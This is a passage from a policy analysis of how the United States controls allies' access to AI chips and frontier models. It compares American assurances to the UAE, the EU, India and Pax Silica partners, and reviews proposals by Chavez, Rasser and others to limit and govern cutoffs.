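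Neither the EU nor Japan has an equivalent of the American rule that covers goods made abroad with American technology. If a Malaysian company resells a Dutch machine to China, Dutch authorities generally have to rely on promises the first buyer made when it applied for the licence.

An ally asked to match the November 2026 rule would have an even harder time. Whether American law covers remote access to computing power is disputed, and export laws elsewhere mostly deal with goods, software and technology that cross a border. Many allies would probably need new legislation. A deal would therefore exclude some of the most willing partners unless it gave them time to change their laws before requiring matching controls.

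### Staying out of Chinese-led AI bodies

In July 2026 President Xi Jinping launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, through which China promotes its open-weight models. The next month Reuters saw a draft State Department letter telling partners they could not belong to both sides. The letter was addressed to the 35 signatories of a June American statement on AI, according to the Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post.

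The draft said that signing the Pax Silica declaration "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with it, though it did not name China. The immediate target seems to have been Kazakhstan, which has minerals that Washington wants and is the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and the Chinese initiative. A US official told Reuters that a country could hardly be a trusted partner in one technology system while joining a Chinese plan for another.

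It is unclear whether the State Department sent the letter. Reuters could not find out when it would go out or whether officials would change it first, and *Draft US Letter Tells 35 Partners to Pick an AI Coalition* (Diarra, 2026) still described it as unsent on 17 August.

The penalty in the draft was exclusion from the American coalition. Reuters did not report any threat to stop exporting chips or models to countries that refused. Britain or Japan would lose little by staying out of the Chinese body. A country that trades heavily with both powers would give up some influence over Chinese AI policy, though it could still download Chinese open-weight models. But it might not be able to rely on China as a fallback, because Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models.

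### What the rules offered in return

None of these rules promised continued access to allies that met the conditions. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) came closest, saying that countries and companies willing to accept security measures "will receive access to AI models and large IC clusters" (large groups of chips). The White House called the status it would give the most trusted companies "enduring".

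The legal text was much weaker. BIS could revoke a company's status for breaking the conditions. It could also revoke a middle-tier company's status if either government ended the arrangement between them, and the rule did not limit Washington's reasons for ending it. A company that had met every condition could therefore lose its status because of a dispute between the two governments.

The rule contained a small protection for foreign users. Trusted operators could rent out computing power for running finished models, and BIS would forbid this only if it placed equivalent restrictions on data centres in the United States. This would have made it harder to single out foreigners, as Lutnick did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. But the protection covered only these operators' services, and BIS could have removed it by amending the rule.

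Reuters' accounts of the 2026 draft mention no American commitment to keep supplying a country that has invested. The November rule offers licences and exemptions, but no assurance that they will last. Johnson notes that BIS issued the rule without prior notice or public comment. An ally cannot reverse its concessions so quickly. Once it has paid for an American data centre or its toolmakers have lost their Chinese customers, it has little left to withhold if Washington changes the terms.

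## What has the United States promised so far?

Since 2024, the United States has given its partners several assurances about AI, separate from its export rules. The closest to a promise against cutoffs is one that India says it received in June 2026, but nobody has published it in writing. In the written assurances, American officials mostly commit to trying to provide access, without saying how long it will last. The only arrangement known to carry penalties is a contract between two companies.

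### Chips for the United Arab Emirates

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and took a seat on its board. US officials worried about G42's past ties to Chinese companies such as Huawei. To reassure them, the two companies signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, it is a contract between Microsoft and G42, though both governments had a say in the negotiations.

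Microsoft and G42 have not released the text of their agreement, but *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) pieces together its main terms from public reports. G42 must obey US export law, raise its security standards and screen its customers to keep out Chinese entities. A joint committee is meant to meet every quarter to check compliance. The agreement provides for financial penalties and for arbitration in London, so Microsoft could seek a remedy without going to an Emirati court.

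G42 also did things the agreement did not require, such as removing Huawei equipment and selling its stakes in Chinese technology companies. In September 2024 the US government then licensed exports of advanced chips to a facility that Microsoft runs in the UAE. Public accounts describe no US obligation to keep that licence in force. If BIS revoked it, G42 could not take the US government to arbitration in London, because the government is not a party to the contract.

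The two governments made their own deal, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025. Its first project is Stargate UAE, a planned ten-square-mile data-centre campus that G42 is paying for and American companies will largely equip. The UAE agreed to adopt security rules compatible with American ones and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it builds at home.

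In return, the United States would reportedly allow exports of up to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to the UAE each year under a preliminary agreement. G42 would get 100,000, and American companies operating in the UAE would get the other 400,000. Most of the computing power in the UAE would therefore belong to companies that must obey US government orders.

Chavez found in October 2025 that the US government had not yet authorised the exports, and that Stargate UAE had no equivalent of the Microsoft-G42 agreement. The following month, the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 top-end Blackwell chips to G42, subject to security and reporting conditions. That was about a third of what G42 had hoped to receive in a year. The partnership may have made approval easier, but the Commerce Department still decided how many chips to release and when.

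In spring 2026 the United States promised the UAE "ironclad" supply under the partnership. This is the strongest term in any of the assurances, but it has no meaning in export-control law. Advanced chips bound for the UAE still need a licence, which BIS can revoke without notice.

The promise also did not protect Emirati users of American models, who lost access to Fable 5 in June along with everybody else. The UAE had already accepted American conditions and agreed to invest in the United States. Omran Sharaf, its assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, then asked for trusted partners to be "included in the process" of controlling such technologies, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. He wanted both sides to apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed."

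### One paragraph in the EU's trade deal

In a joint statement on trade with the European Union, issued on 21 August 2025, the United States said that it would "endeavour to facilitate" exports of AI chips to the EU once the EU had security requirements in line with its own. The EU planned to adopt these requirements to stop technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". It also said that it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips for its computing centres. Most of the statement concerns tariffs.

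The United States has therefore promised only to try, and only after the EU has acted. The EU could take years to meet that condition because of the gaps in its export-control law. Until it does, the United States can say that its own commitment has not yet taken effect.

The assurance also covers only chip exports, so Washington did not break it by cutting Europeans off from Anthropic's models ten months later. The United States did not promise to keep allowing repairs or updates for chips that Europeans had already bought.

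The EU promised little that anyone could enforce either. It only "intends" to buy the chips, and the European Commission cannot make private companies buy from Nvidia. The statement is political and sets up no court or arbitrator for disputes. If the United States held back chips, the EU could withhold its own tariff cuts, but that would put the whole trade deal at risk over one paragraph of it.

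After the June order, the EU tried to set up regular talks with Washington on AI. Axios reported that an EU delegation was in the United States at the start of July to settle what a technology dialogue would cover, how often the two sides would meet and how senior the participants would be. The agenda was expected to include frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said beforehand that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation."

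These discussions were only about holding further talks, and the Commerce Department kept its power to withdraw access throughout. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received Mythos 5 in September, but Anthropic had made that offer before the delegation travelled, so this is poor evidence that the dialogue was working.

### The trusted-partner talks at Évian

G7 leaders discussed access to American models at their summit in Évian in June 2026, while the order against Anthropic was still in force. Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026) reported for Reuters, in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*, that the proposal was to let "a limited number" of trusted partners use the most advanced models. The case for it was partly military, because broader access could help G7 countries build stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China, according to The Jerusalem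 Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*.

Europeans thought they already qualified as trusted partners. "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe," Regnier said (quoted in Bertuzzi, *AI takes centre stage at G7*). The order was especially awkward for Europeans who favoured working with Washington, because it came just as the EU was preparing to join Pax Silica. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, wanted more than trusted-partner status. On his way to the summit, he said that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI" (Chan 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*).

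The leaders also took the idea to the companies. Rose (2026), in *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, describes it as a bid to have frontier models shared. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were on the guest list for the working lunch on 17 June, along with those of smaller developers such as France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere. But an agreement with the American companies alone would have been of limited use. Anthropic's chief executive could not have promised Carney access to Fable 5 that week, because the Commerce Department had forbidden it.

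The G7 summit ended without agreement on a trusted-partner scheme. The leaders discussed one, and in their joint statement they pledged closer cooperation on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), a Danish newspaper report. They did not say who would qualify, what partners would have to do or whether the United States could remove them. The G7 has no formal powers, so American export officials would have had to carry out any scheme the leaders agreed on.

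Pressure for a US promise eased once Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic again managed foreign access to Mythos through its Project Glasswing, which it had said would admit 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. A foreign hospital or utility could get the model by joining the company's programme, but it had no promise from the US government.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed in Paris on 9 November, mentions the Évian meeting. Britain, Canada, France and Japan signed, as did Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but the United States did not. The declaration covers safety tests, incident reports and warning systems, and it contains no commitment to maintain anyone's access. Its only passage on switching models off commits developers to having mechanisms that can restrict, pause or shut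 down the models they control.

### What India heard

The second Pax Silica summit opened in Washington a week after Évian. On 24 June S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's technology ministry, met Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica. India wanted to know whether it could rely on models such as Anthropic's Claude. "We can't have abrupt cutoffs," Krishnan said, according to Open Magazine's *US, India Working on Structured Framework for Safe Rollout* (2026).

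The next day Krishnan told reporters that the Americans had "certainly mentioned" that access to a technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off," according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*. That article quotes him as adding, "I think that was ensured," while Patel (2026), in *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance*, has "I think that was an assurance." In both versions, Krishnan was giving his impression of a conversation, and he called its result an "understanding".

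The words "once it is provided" limit the promise to technology India already has, so it does not cover the next model. Developers replace frontier models quickly. OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.6 in June and had released GPT-6 Astra by September. The United States could have kept India waiting for Astra without breaking its promise, as long as Indians could still use GPT-5.6. It is also unclear when a technology counts as provided. In June, ENISA had an offer of access but no working connection. An Indian agency in that position might have had no claim.

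The limit may have been deliberate. Krishnan told reporters in the same conversation that the United States was considering a way to review models before their release. A government could reasonably combine the two policies by checking a model carefully before release and then leaving it alone. This would give importers some security, because they would not build a hospital system, for example, on a model that Washington had yet to clear.

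But the United States was not following that policy on the day Krishnan described it. Indian users had lost Fable 5 on 12 June and still could not use it. If the assurance applied to technology already provided, it should have applied to Fable 5. Nobody reported Krishnan saying the Americans had offered to restore it. Perhaps the Americans meant only future cutoffs.

Krishnan gave a second account to the Indian news agency ANI, saying the Americans had explained how "they will ensure that for trusted partners, access will not be an issue". This version is broader than the first because it covers access in general, which might include new models, but it applies only to "trusted partners". He did not say whether India had that status or whether Washington could take it away.

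Helberg also spoke to ANI but did not repeat the promise. He called the talks "very sensitive national security discussions" and said both sides wanted a "gradual, measured approach" to releasing the models. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* adds that he did not respond to the newspaper's questions about Anthropic at the summit. A State Department representative told the newspaper that American technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies were "not mutually exclusive". These remarks neither confirm nor contradict what Krishnan said.

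Even a public confirmation from Helberg would have had limited value. He works for the State Department, and the Commerce Department issued the June order without having to consult other agencies. If Commerce issued another such order, India could complain to Helberg that he had broken his promise, but he could not withdraw the order.

Krishnan reported no specific duties India had taken on in exchange. He did not seem to treat the matter as settled, because he said in the same remarks that a country should have at least three or four trusted suppliers for the technologies it depends on.

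### Pax Silica and its declarations

When India joined Pax Silica in New Delhi in February 2026, Helberg said that the partners were saying "no to weaponised dependency", according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026). The coalition has produced three joint texts, which might be expected to contain a promise against cutoffs.

The first is the Pax Silica Declaration of December 2025, reproduced in the Government of Lithuania's *Pax Silica Declaration*. The signatories say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, which includes chips, data centres and frontier models. This covers far more than the EU's trade deal but uses the same cautious verb, "endeavor". The declaration does not define a trusted partner, and the signatories do not promise that access will continue.

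In return, the signatories agree to cooperate in protecting sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". A US official could cite that phrase to defend a cutoff, since the June order was meant to keep a powerful model out of the wrong hands. The declaration also has no complaints procedure. The European Commission has confirmed that the declaration is not legally binding, according to a Euronews report cited in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

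Press counts of Pax Silica's signatories differ, but official sources agree on the first seven. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) and Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) both list Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The EU joined in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). It was one of ten new signatories that week, which brought the total to 24. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the American technology think tank ITIF, puts the total at 25 by August. Counts differ partly because sources treat the EU and Taiwan differently. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, for example, lists them separately from 24 countries.

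Pax Silica's membership is a poor guide to which countries the United States regards as its closest allies. Kazakhstan is a member, but Canada, a G7 country and NATO ally, is not. A promise to protect access for "Pax Silica members" would therefore cover Kazakhstan and leave out Canada.

The second text is the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity, which 35 countries signed at the June summit. The State Department published the text and the list of signatories on 26 June, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The statement is mostly about regulation. According to Patel's summary, the signatories favour rules that help companies build and test AI, and will work together to expand access to computing power and encourage investment in data centres. His summary includes no promise to keep existing services running.

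Helberg said at the summit that the statement reflected the idea that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction." His government was then restricting every foreigner's access to Fable 5. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the statement is about how countries regulate AI at home and leaves each free to control its exports.

Ten governments signed the third text, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November 2026. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) gives the State Department's list: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United States. Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* (2026) reported that Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to follow within days.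 Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026), published on 3 December, still lists ten signatories, but its dateline is 17 November, so it does not show whether the Europeans signed later.

The San Francisco Declaration is more specific than the other two about what the partners must protect. It covers sensitive technologies, from software to manufacturing know-how, and critical infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and digital platforms. The signatories recognise that disrupting these systems could seriously harm essential services. They also want to address economic coercion and to diversify their suppliers so that they keep access to critical technologies.

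The declaration's reported text has no clause that limits what one signatory may do to another. The threats it describes are theft, illicit transfer and control by hostile actors, though an ally could argue that a sudden American cutoff is also the sort of disruption it warns about. The declaration proposes five working groups, on subjects such as pro-innovation policy and supply-chain cooperation. None has continued access as its stated subject, though the group on security and resilience could take it up. Some EU members worry that the American rules are too broad and could limit Europe's freedom to regulate, according to 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times.

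Being a founding member of Pax Silica did not spare Singapore from new US export controls. On the same day that Singapore signed the declaration as one of ten "aligned partners", BIS announced its new licence requirement for advanced chips shipped there. BIS may have good reasons to worry about diversion through Singapore.

### The assurances compared

| Assurance | Who gave it | Form | What it covers | What the partner owes | What follows if it is broken |
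|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft-G42 agreement, 2024 | Microsoft and G42, with input from both governments | Unpublished contract between companies | Microsoft's cloud and AI services in G42's data centres | Compliance with US export law, better security, no Chinese customers | Penalties and London arbitration between the companies; no claim against the US government |
| US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, 2025–26 | US government | Framework between governments, later an "ironclad" promise | Supply of American AI technology, chiefly chips | Compatible security rules, investment in US data centres | No known penalty; BIS can still refuse or revoke licences |
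| EU-US joint statement, August 2025 | US government | Political statement on trade | An effort to ease chip exports | Security rules like those of the US; planned purchases of $40 billion | No court or arbitrator; the EU could withhold tariff cuts |
| Évian talks, June 2026 | Nobody; G7 leaders discussed it | Talks | Frontier models for a few trusted partners | Not settled | No promise to break |
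| Assurance to India, June 2026 | US officials, according to Krishnan | Oral, reported by the receiving side | Technology "once it is provided" | No specific duty reported | No known penalty |
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | All signatories | Non-binding declaration | An effort to give trusted partners access to all AI technology | Cooperation on investment security and protecting technology | No remedy in the text |
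| AI Opportunity statement, June 2026 | 35 signatories | Political statement | Cooperation to expand access to computing power | Support for pro-growth regulation | No remedy reported |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Ten governments | Political declaration | Joint protection of technology and infrastructure | Stronger enforcement of its own protective policies | No remedy reported |

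## What rules have been proposed?

The US government has promised several partners access to AI without saying publicly what would justify a cutoff or what procedure it would follow. In July 2026 Chavez proposed rules on both points. Other writers have worked on parts of the problem, such as deadlines for emergency orders and the terms on which a country should buy AI.

### Chavez's limits on cutoffs

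Chavez wants the United States to name the few situations in which it would cut allies off from AI, and to keep critical systems running when it does. He does not ask it to give up this power, because he thinks it never will.

Chavez's rules would protect allies and trusted partners only while they keep their security commitments. He does not specify these commitments, but guarding data centres and screening customers would be obvious candidates. The rules would focus on systems whose failure would harm the public, such as those used in health care and critical infrastructure. A hospital in Lyon that reads scans with an American model would qualify, but a nearby design studio that subscribes to the same model probably would not. This focus makes the promise less burdensome for Washington, but it requires someone to decide in advance which customers count, and Chavez does not say who would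 do so.

Under Chavez's proposal, the United States could cut off a protected partner only for specific reasons: sanctions evasion, diversion to banned users, prohibited military or intelligence use, a serious security breach or the theft of model weights. A tariff dispute would not count, and neither would a decision by an international court, such as the arrest warrant that led to the US sanctions on Karim Khan. But the list ends with "similar damaging actions", which an official who wanted to cut off a partner could interpret broadly. Anyone turning the list into law would have to drop that phrase or specify who decides what counts as similar.

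In an ordinary case, the government would first tell the partner what was wrong and give it a chance to fix the problem. For instance, a data centre that had rented chips to a banned company could end the contract and tighten its screening.

The government would also have to state which legal authority it was using, so it could not present a cutoff as a company enforcing its own terms. An ally would then at least know whom to complain to. The rule would help less with informal requests like the one over GPT-5.6, which need no legal authority.

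Under Chavez's proposal, the government could move faster in an emergency. He wants emergencies "narrowly defined" but does not define them, and he sets no limit on how long an emergency order could last. This is the biggest gap in his proposal, since officials who order a sudden cutoff will nearly always believe they face an emergency.

A full cutoff would come last, after milder measures such as slowing the service or supervising a handover. Even then, AI systems that an ally relies on for essential public services would keep running. This protection would make the threat of a cutoff less of a deterrent, because a government could let chips leak to China and still keep its hospital systems. The United States would have to respond in some other way, perhaps by refusing to ship more chips.

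Chavez adds a rule for when the government restricts a whole model or service rather than a particular country or company. The government would have to justify the breadth of the restriction and choose the narrowest one that addressed its concern. Where possible, it would limit particular uses, institutions or users before excluding all foreigners.

He proposes separate limits on American demands for foreign data. For example, US investigators would normally ask a foreign government body for its data directly instead of going to its American cloud provider.

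### From export deals to a statute

Chavez proposes testing these rules in deals under the American AI Exports Program and later writing them into law. President Trump ordered the creation of the programme in July 2025 to sell complete sets of American AI technology abroad, so that fewer countries depend on Chinese technology. The Commerce Department, which now prefers the term "Super Intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", has renamed the programme the American SI Exports Program.

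The International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department office that promotes American exports, set out the rules for an AI export program in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). To take part, companies form a consortium under an American lead company and offer a package with five layers: hardware and cloud infrastructure, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications. Chinese companies cannot join. At least 51% of the hardware's value should normally be American, and American owners should hold at least 51% of any company whose model is in the package.

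A foreign company can supply the main hardware or the model only as a "national champion", and only for its home country. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) gives the example of the French developer Mistral, which could provide the model in a package for France if American companies supplied the other layers.

Consortia submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The Commerce Department chose 33 of them on 16 November. Nineteen companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead these consortia, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that American commercial diplomats will offer the consortia's packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", and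 that chosen packages get faster export-control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. In a second phase, which takes applications from 30 November, companies can seek support for a single deal without offering all five layers.

The White House also plans to send a "tech corps" within the Peace Corps to help importing countries use AI in public services, according to the Atlantic Council. If the plan works, American AI will end up in many of the services that Chavez most wants to protect.

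The programme currently gives foreign buyers no protection. The government does not guarantee that a chosen consortium will receive or keep an export licence, and every sale remains subject to the usual controls. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the White House science office has not guaranteed uninterrupted access to the most advanced systems independent of export licensing, although it has promoted the idea that countries can build "sovereign" AI on American technology.

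Chavez proposes that each deal bind both the government and the companies. The government would write its limits on cutoffs into the deal. The companies would have to let customers hold their own encryption keys, see who has accessed their systems and move to another provider. They would also need plans to keep the service running. Most companies already sell these features, but they could no longer withdraw them at will, and every supplier in the package would have to offer them.

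Europe would be a natural place to try Chavez's rules first. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would sort services into four levels of assurance and require government agencies to use the higher levels for sensitive work. The act could shut American providers out of the middle levels because of the US government's power over them, although the European Commission would have some room to certify non-European companies. Chavez suggests putting his rules into a few deals covering this sensitive work, which would give the Commission grounds to certify the American providers. Washington would limit its own power in return for access to European government contracts. Chavez argues that if the Commission still refused, it would show that the act was really meant to favour European companies.

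A practical problem with this plan is that the US government may not be a party to the sale when a consortium sells a package to a foreign hospital, so it would have to sign a separate agreement. The government can make such agreements. On 23 November, the Commerce Department agreed with Qatar to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Two-thirds of the chips are for data centres that American companies operate. Qatar now has a quantity and an end date, which is more than the EU has, but the department announced no limit on its power to refuse or revoke the licences.

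A deal with the Commerce Department might also not cover sanctions. When Commerce chooses export packages, it must consult the State, War and Energy departments and the White House science office, but not the Treasury, which administers sanctions. Unless the Treasury also signed the deal, it could still cut off a customer whose access Commerce had promised to protect.

The programme would also cover few of the people who need protection. Most allies buy American AI through ordinary commercial channels, and Chavez thinks they should keep doing so. He hopes terms tested in a few deals would become a template for all American providers.

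Others doubt that the programme will develop in this direction. GPPi warns that the US government could use it as leverage, for example by offering restricted technology only to countries that buy American products at every layer. An ally would then depend on the United States for more of its technology before getting any promise about cutoffs. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the programme to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. That criticism gives some support to Chavez's plan, because companies cannot limit government cutoffs by themselves.

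Chavez wants Congress to eventually put the terms into a statute, because any administration can drop a promise that exists only in a programme or an executive order, while the powers to cut off allies rest on permanent laws. So far the House has instead passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would widen export controls.

### Deadlines and proof

Chavez does not say how long an emergency order could last or what evidence the government would need. Rasser (2026) answers both questions in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, wants Congress to create an independent agency to review the security of frontier models.

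The agency would normally review a model for 30 days before its release. If somebody later reported an acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then issue a temporary order. Outside experts would have to validate the finding, and the agency would have to publish or file a written decision within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof throughout. An order would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines, and courts could review the result.

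Rasser also matches the response to the danger:

| Problem found | Response |
|---|---|
| A narrow way around the model's safeguards | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people who would misuse the model | Conditional release, narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk capability with safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and a required fix |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order, a classified review and escalation to other agencies |

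Seventy-two hours is very little time to examine a frontier model, which developers test for months. Rasser replies that the agency would only have to check one specific claim, using test results it already held from the review before release. The government's existing testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has done more than 40 evaluations, but it has only about 30 staff and the commerce secretary can replace its leaders. Rasser would give the new agency protected funding and leaders with fixed terms.

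These rules would help allies mainly by making American decisions slower and better documented, but they would not give any ally a right to access. They cover only security problems in models, so they would not stop the United States from cutting off a partner over an unrelated dispute. Rasser hopes that the agency and allied governments would eventually recognise each other's evaluations, with common test standards to follow and aligned export controls as a distant goal.

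### Better terms for close allies

The Chicago Policy Review predicts that allies will get different versions of the same model. It proposes that Washington agree on a framework with them before a series of improvised orders ranks them without their input. Allies would need to know what determines the level of capability they receive, when the United States can restrict it, and what protects them from suddenly losing access.

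The framework would treat hosted access separately from transfers of model weights and set out when security concerns could change the terms of an ordinary commercial release. In return for better access, allies would adopt common cybersecurity standards, report incidents, control who uses the technology and limit its onward transfer.

The Chicago Policy Review leaves its three questions for the governments to answer, but it predicts that the best terms would go to Japan, Britain, Australia and a few European states, which would negotiate for stronger models, shorter delays and firmer guarantees. Other partners might get closer monitoring and less notice before losing access. Such a framework could formalize the lower rank of a country like Poland.

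### Agreements with developers

Leicht looks at the problem from the buyer's side. Most countries now get AI through ordinary subscriptions, programming interfaces or free open-weight models. He considers these channels too unreliable for something a whole economy depends on, partly because developers keep changing their prices and products.

Leicht wants governments to negotiate framework agreements with the major developers. Under each agreement, the developer would supply certain capabilities directly to the government. The agreement would also set guarantees and conditions for the developer's contracts with private companies in that country. OpenAI already makes deals with countries under its Stargate initiative, but Leicht says most are too limited to supply an entire economy. He thinks the technology agreement between Britain and the United States came closest to what he has in mind,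 though it has stalled.

A framework agreement would let a country bargain as one large customer, which could get it better prices and easier ways to switch providers. It would offer much less protection against a government order, which overrides any contract. Leicht wants the US government to endorse such deals, which might make it more reluctant to interrupt them.

Leicht also worked on the Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026), which argues for exports from an American perspective. The paper argues that the market alone will neglect some strategically important countries, because companies prefer lucrative customers and many importers lack money or expertise. It proposes that the US government organise exporters into consortia, help finance projects and use diplomacy to address importers' worries about sovereignty. None of these measures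 limits cutoffs, but such a limit would fit into the diplomatic part.

*American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that US government assurances will not be enough to calm fears of a kill switch. It calls for the export programme to pay for technical safeguards and to offer American open-weight models, which a country can run itself.

### Consultation between governments

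Calcara and Meyers (2026), in *Transatlantic Cooperation on AI and National Security*, make the most modest proposal. Writing in April for CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, they judged that the EU and the United States could not reach a grand agreement on AI because American policy changed too often, EU members disagreed about China, and Washington treated its allies mostly as export markets.

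One proposal is for a small, informal EU-US group on AI export controls. Its members would share information, watch for the diversion of chips and coordinate enforcement in particular sectors. They would also plan together for possible crises, including retaliation against new controls by a third country such as China. The long-term hope is for a club of democracies, perhaps including Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose members would avoid using unilateral measures to bargain with each other.

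A consultation group could give European officials some idea beforehand of what might prompt an American order, and someone to call as soon as one arrived, but it could not stop the order.

The European Commission made a related proposal in its July 2026 action plan on cybersecurity and AI, which aims to create "structured mechanisms for secure access" to advanced systems, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The plan sets a goal for negotiations with developers and governments, and the mechanisms would still need an American commitment to survive an order like the one in June.

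### Four design choices

The proposals differ most on which states qualify, whether the promise covers new models, whether allies must get the same access as Americans, and who decides whether someone has broken the rules.

| Proposal | Which states qualify | New models | Same access as Americans | Who judges a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chavez | Allies and trusted partners that keep security commitments | Mainly protects systems already in use | Not required, but limits on a whole model must be narrow | Apparently the US government, with some form of review |
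| Chicago Policy Review | Allies, with the closest getting the best terms | Covered, at a level that depends on the ally | No | Left open |
| Leicht | Any importer that negotiates an agreement | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
| Rasser | No list; the rules apply to models | Covered by a 30-day review | Responses do not depend on nationality | An independent US agency, then US courts |
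| Calcara and Meyers | The EU first, later other democracies | Left open | Left open | Nobody; the governments consult |

The simplest way to decide which states qualify would be to require a formal alliance. CNAS (2025) suggested letting "select U.S. treaty allies" and their companies into the export programme on a reciprocal basis. But a treaty test would exclude India and the UAE, which have both received some form of American assurance, and include Thailand, despite BIS's worries about diversion there. The Foundation for American Innovation would add important "swing states" in the Global South to the treaty allies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed keeping country tiers but moving India, Israel and Poland up, and using chips to bargain with swing states.

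Chavez relies more on conduct, since a partner has to keep its commitments to stay protected. This rewards countries that take security seriously, but it also creates a loophole. The United States could declare that an ally had broken a commitment, remove its protected status and then cut it off without following the other rules. To close the loophole, a country would need the same notice and chance to fix the problem before losing its status as before losing its access.

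A supplier can more easily promise not to withdraw a model it has already examined than promise to release a new one. Nobody knows in advance what next year's model will be able to do, and officials will not want to commit to releasing it. The assurance that India reported in June covers only existing models, and Chavez's protection for essential services is mostly limited to them too.

An ally with a permanent right to an old model would slowly fall behind as developers released better ones, and its cyber-defence staff would face attackers with newer tools. The supplier could instead promise to decide on a request by a fixed date, without promising to approve it. Rasser's 30-day review would do roughly this for every customer.

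Under an equal-treatment rule, the United States could withdraw a model from allies only if it also withdrew it from Americans. The government would hesitate to take a useful model away from its own voters and companies, so the rule would protect allies even without giving them special status. But it would conflict with much of American policy. According to Calcara and Meyers, Trump said in November 2025 that Nvidia's most advanced chips would be reserved for American companies. The Commerce Department approved a sale to the UAE's G42 the same month, so he did not hold to this strictly, but he clearly favored American users.

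The Chicago Policy Review accepts unequal access and tries to make it predictable, which may be more realistic than requiring equal treatment. Equal treatment doesn't help allies when the government restricts a model for everyone, and it might stop officials from sharing a dangerous model with a few trusted defenders at home while it is being fixed.

Under the deal with Qatar, BIS will monitor whether Qatar keeps the security conditions. BIS also issues the licences, so Qatar has no outside body to turn to if the two disagree about a breach. Chavez wants his deals to include terms on review and says allies should be able to contest cutoffs, but he doesn't name a court or panel to hear their case.

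Rasser would separate the body that checks the evidence from the officials who want to act on it, and let American courts review the outcome. An allied government might still doubt that an American agency and American judges were neutral. None of these proposals includes a joint panel, which would look fairer but would require the United States to share evidence that might be classified, possibly about weaknesses in American networks.

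### The June order under Chavez's rules

The June 2026 order, which followed the discovery of a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, is a good test of Chavez's rules because he wrote partly in response to it. Suppose the United States had already adopted his rules and its main allies had kept their commitments.

Few users would have qualified for protection as operators of essential services, since Fable 5 had been out for only three days. Some of the Mythos 5 partners, which used the model for cyber defence, had a better claim. Ordinary foreign subscribers would have had to rely on the rule that restrictions on a whole model must be narrow. Chavez does not make clear whether that rule protects customers outside critical sectors.

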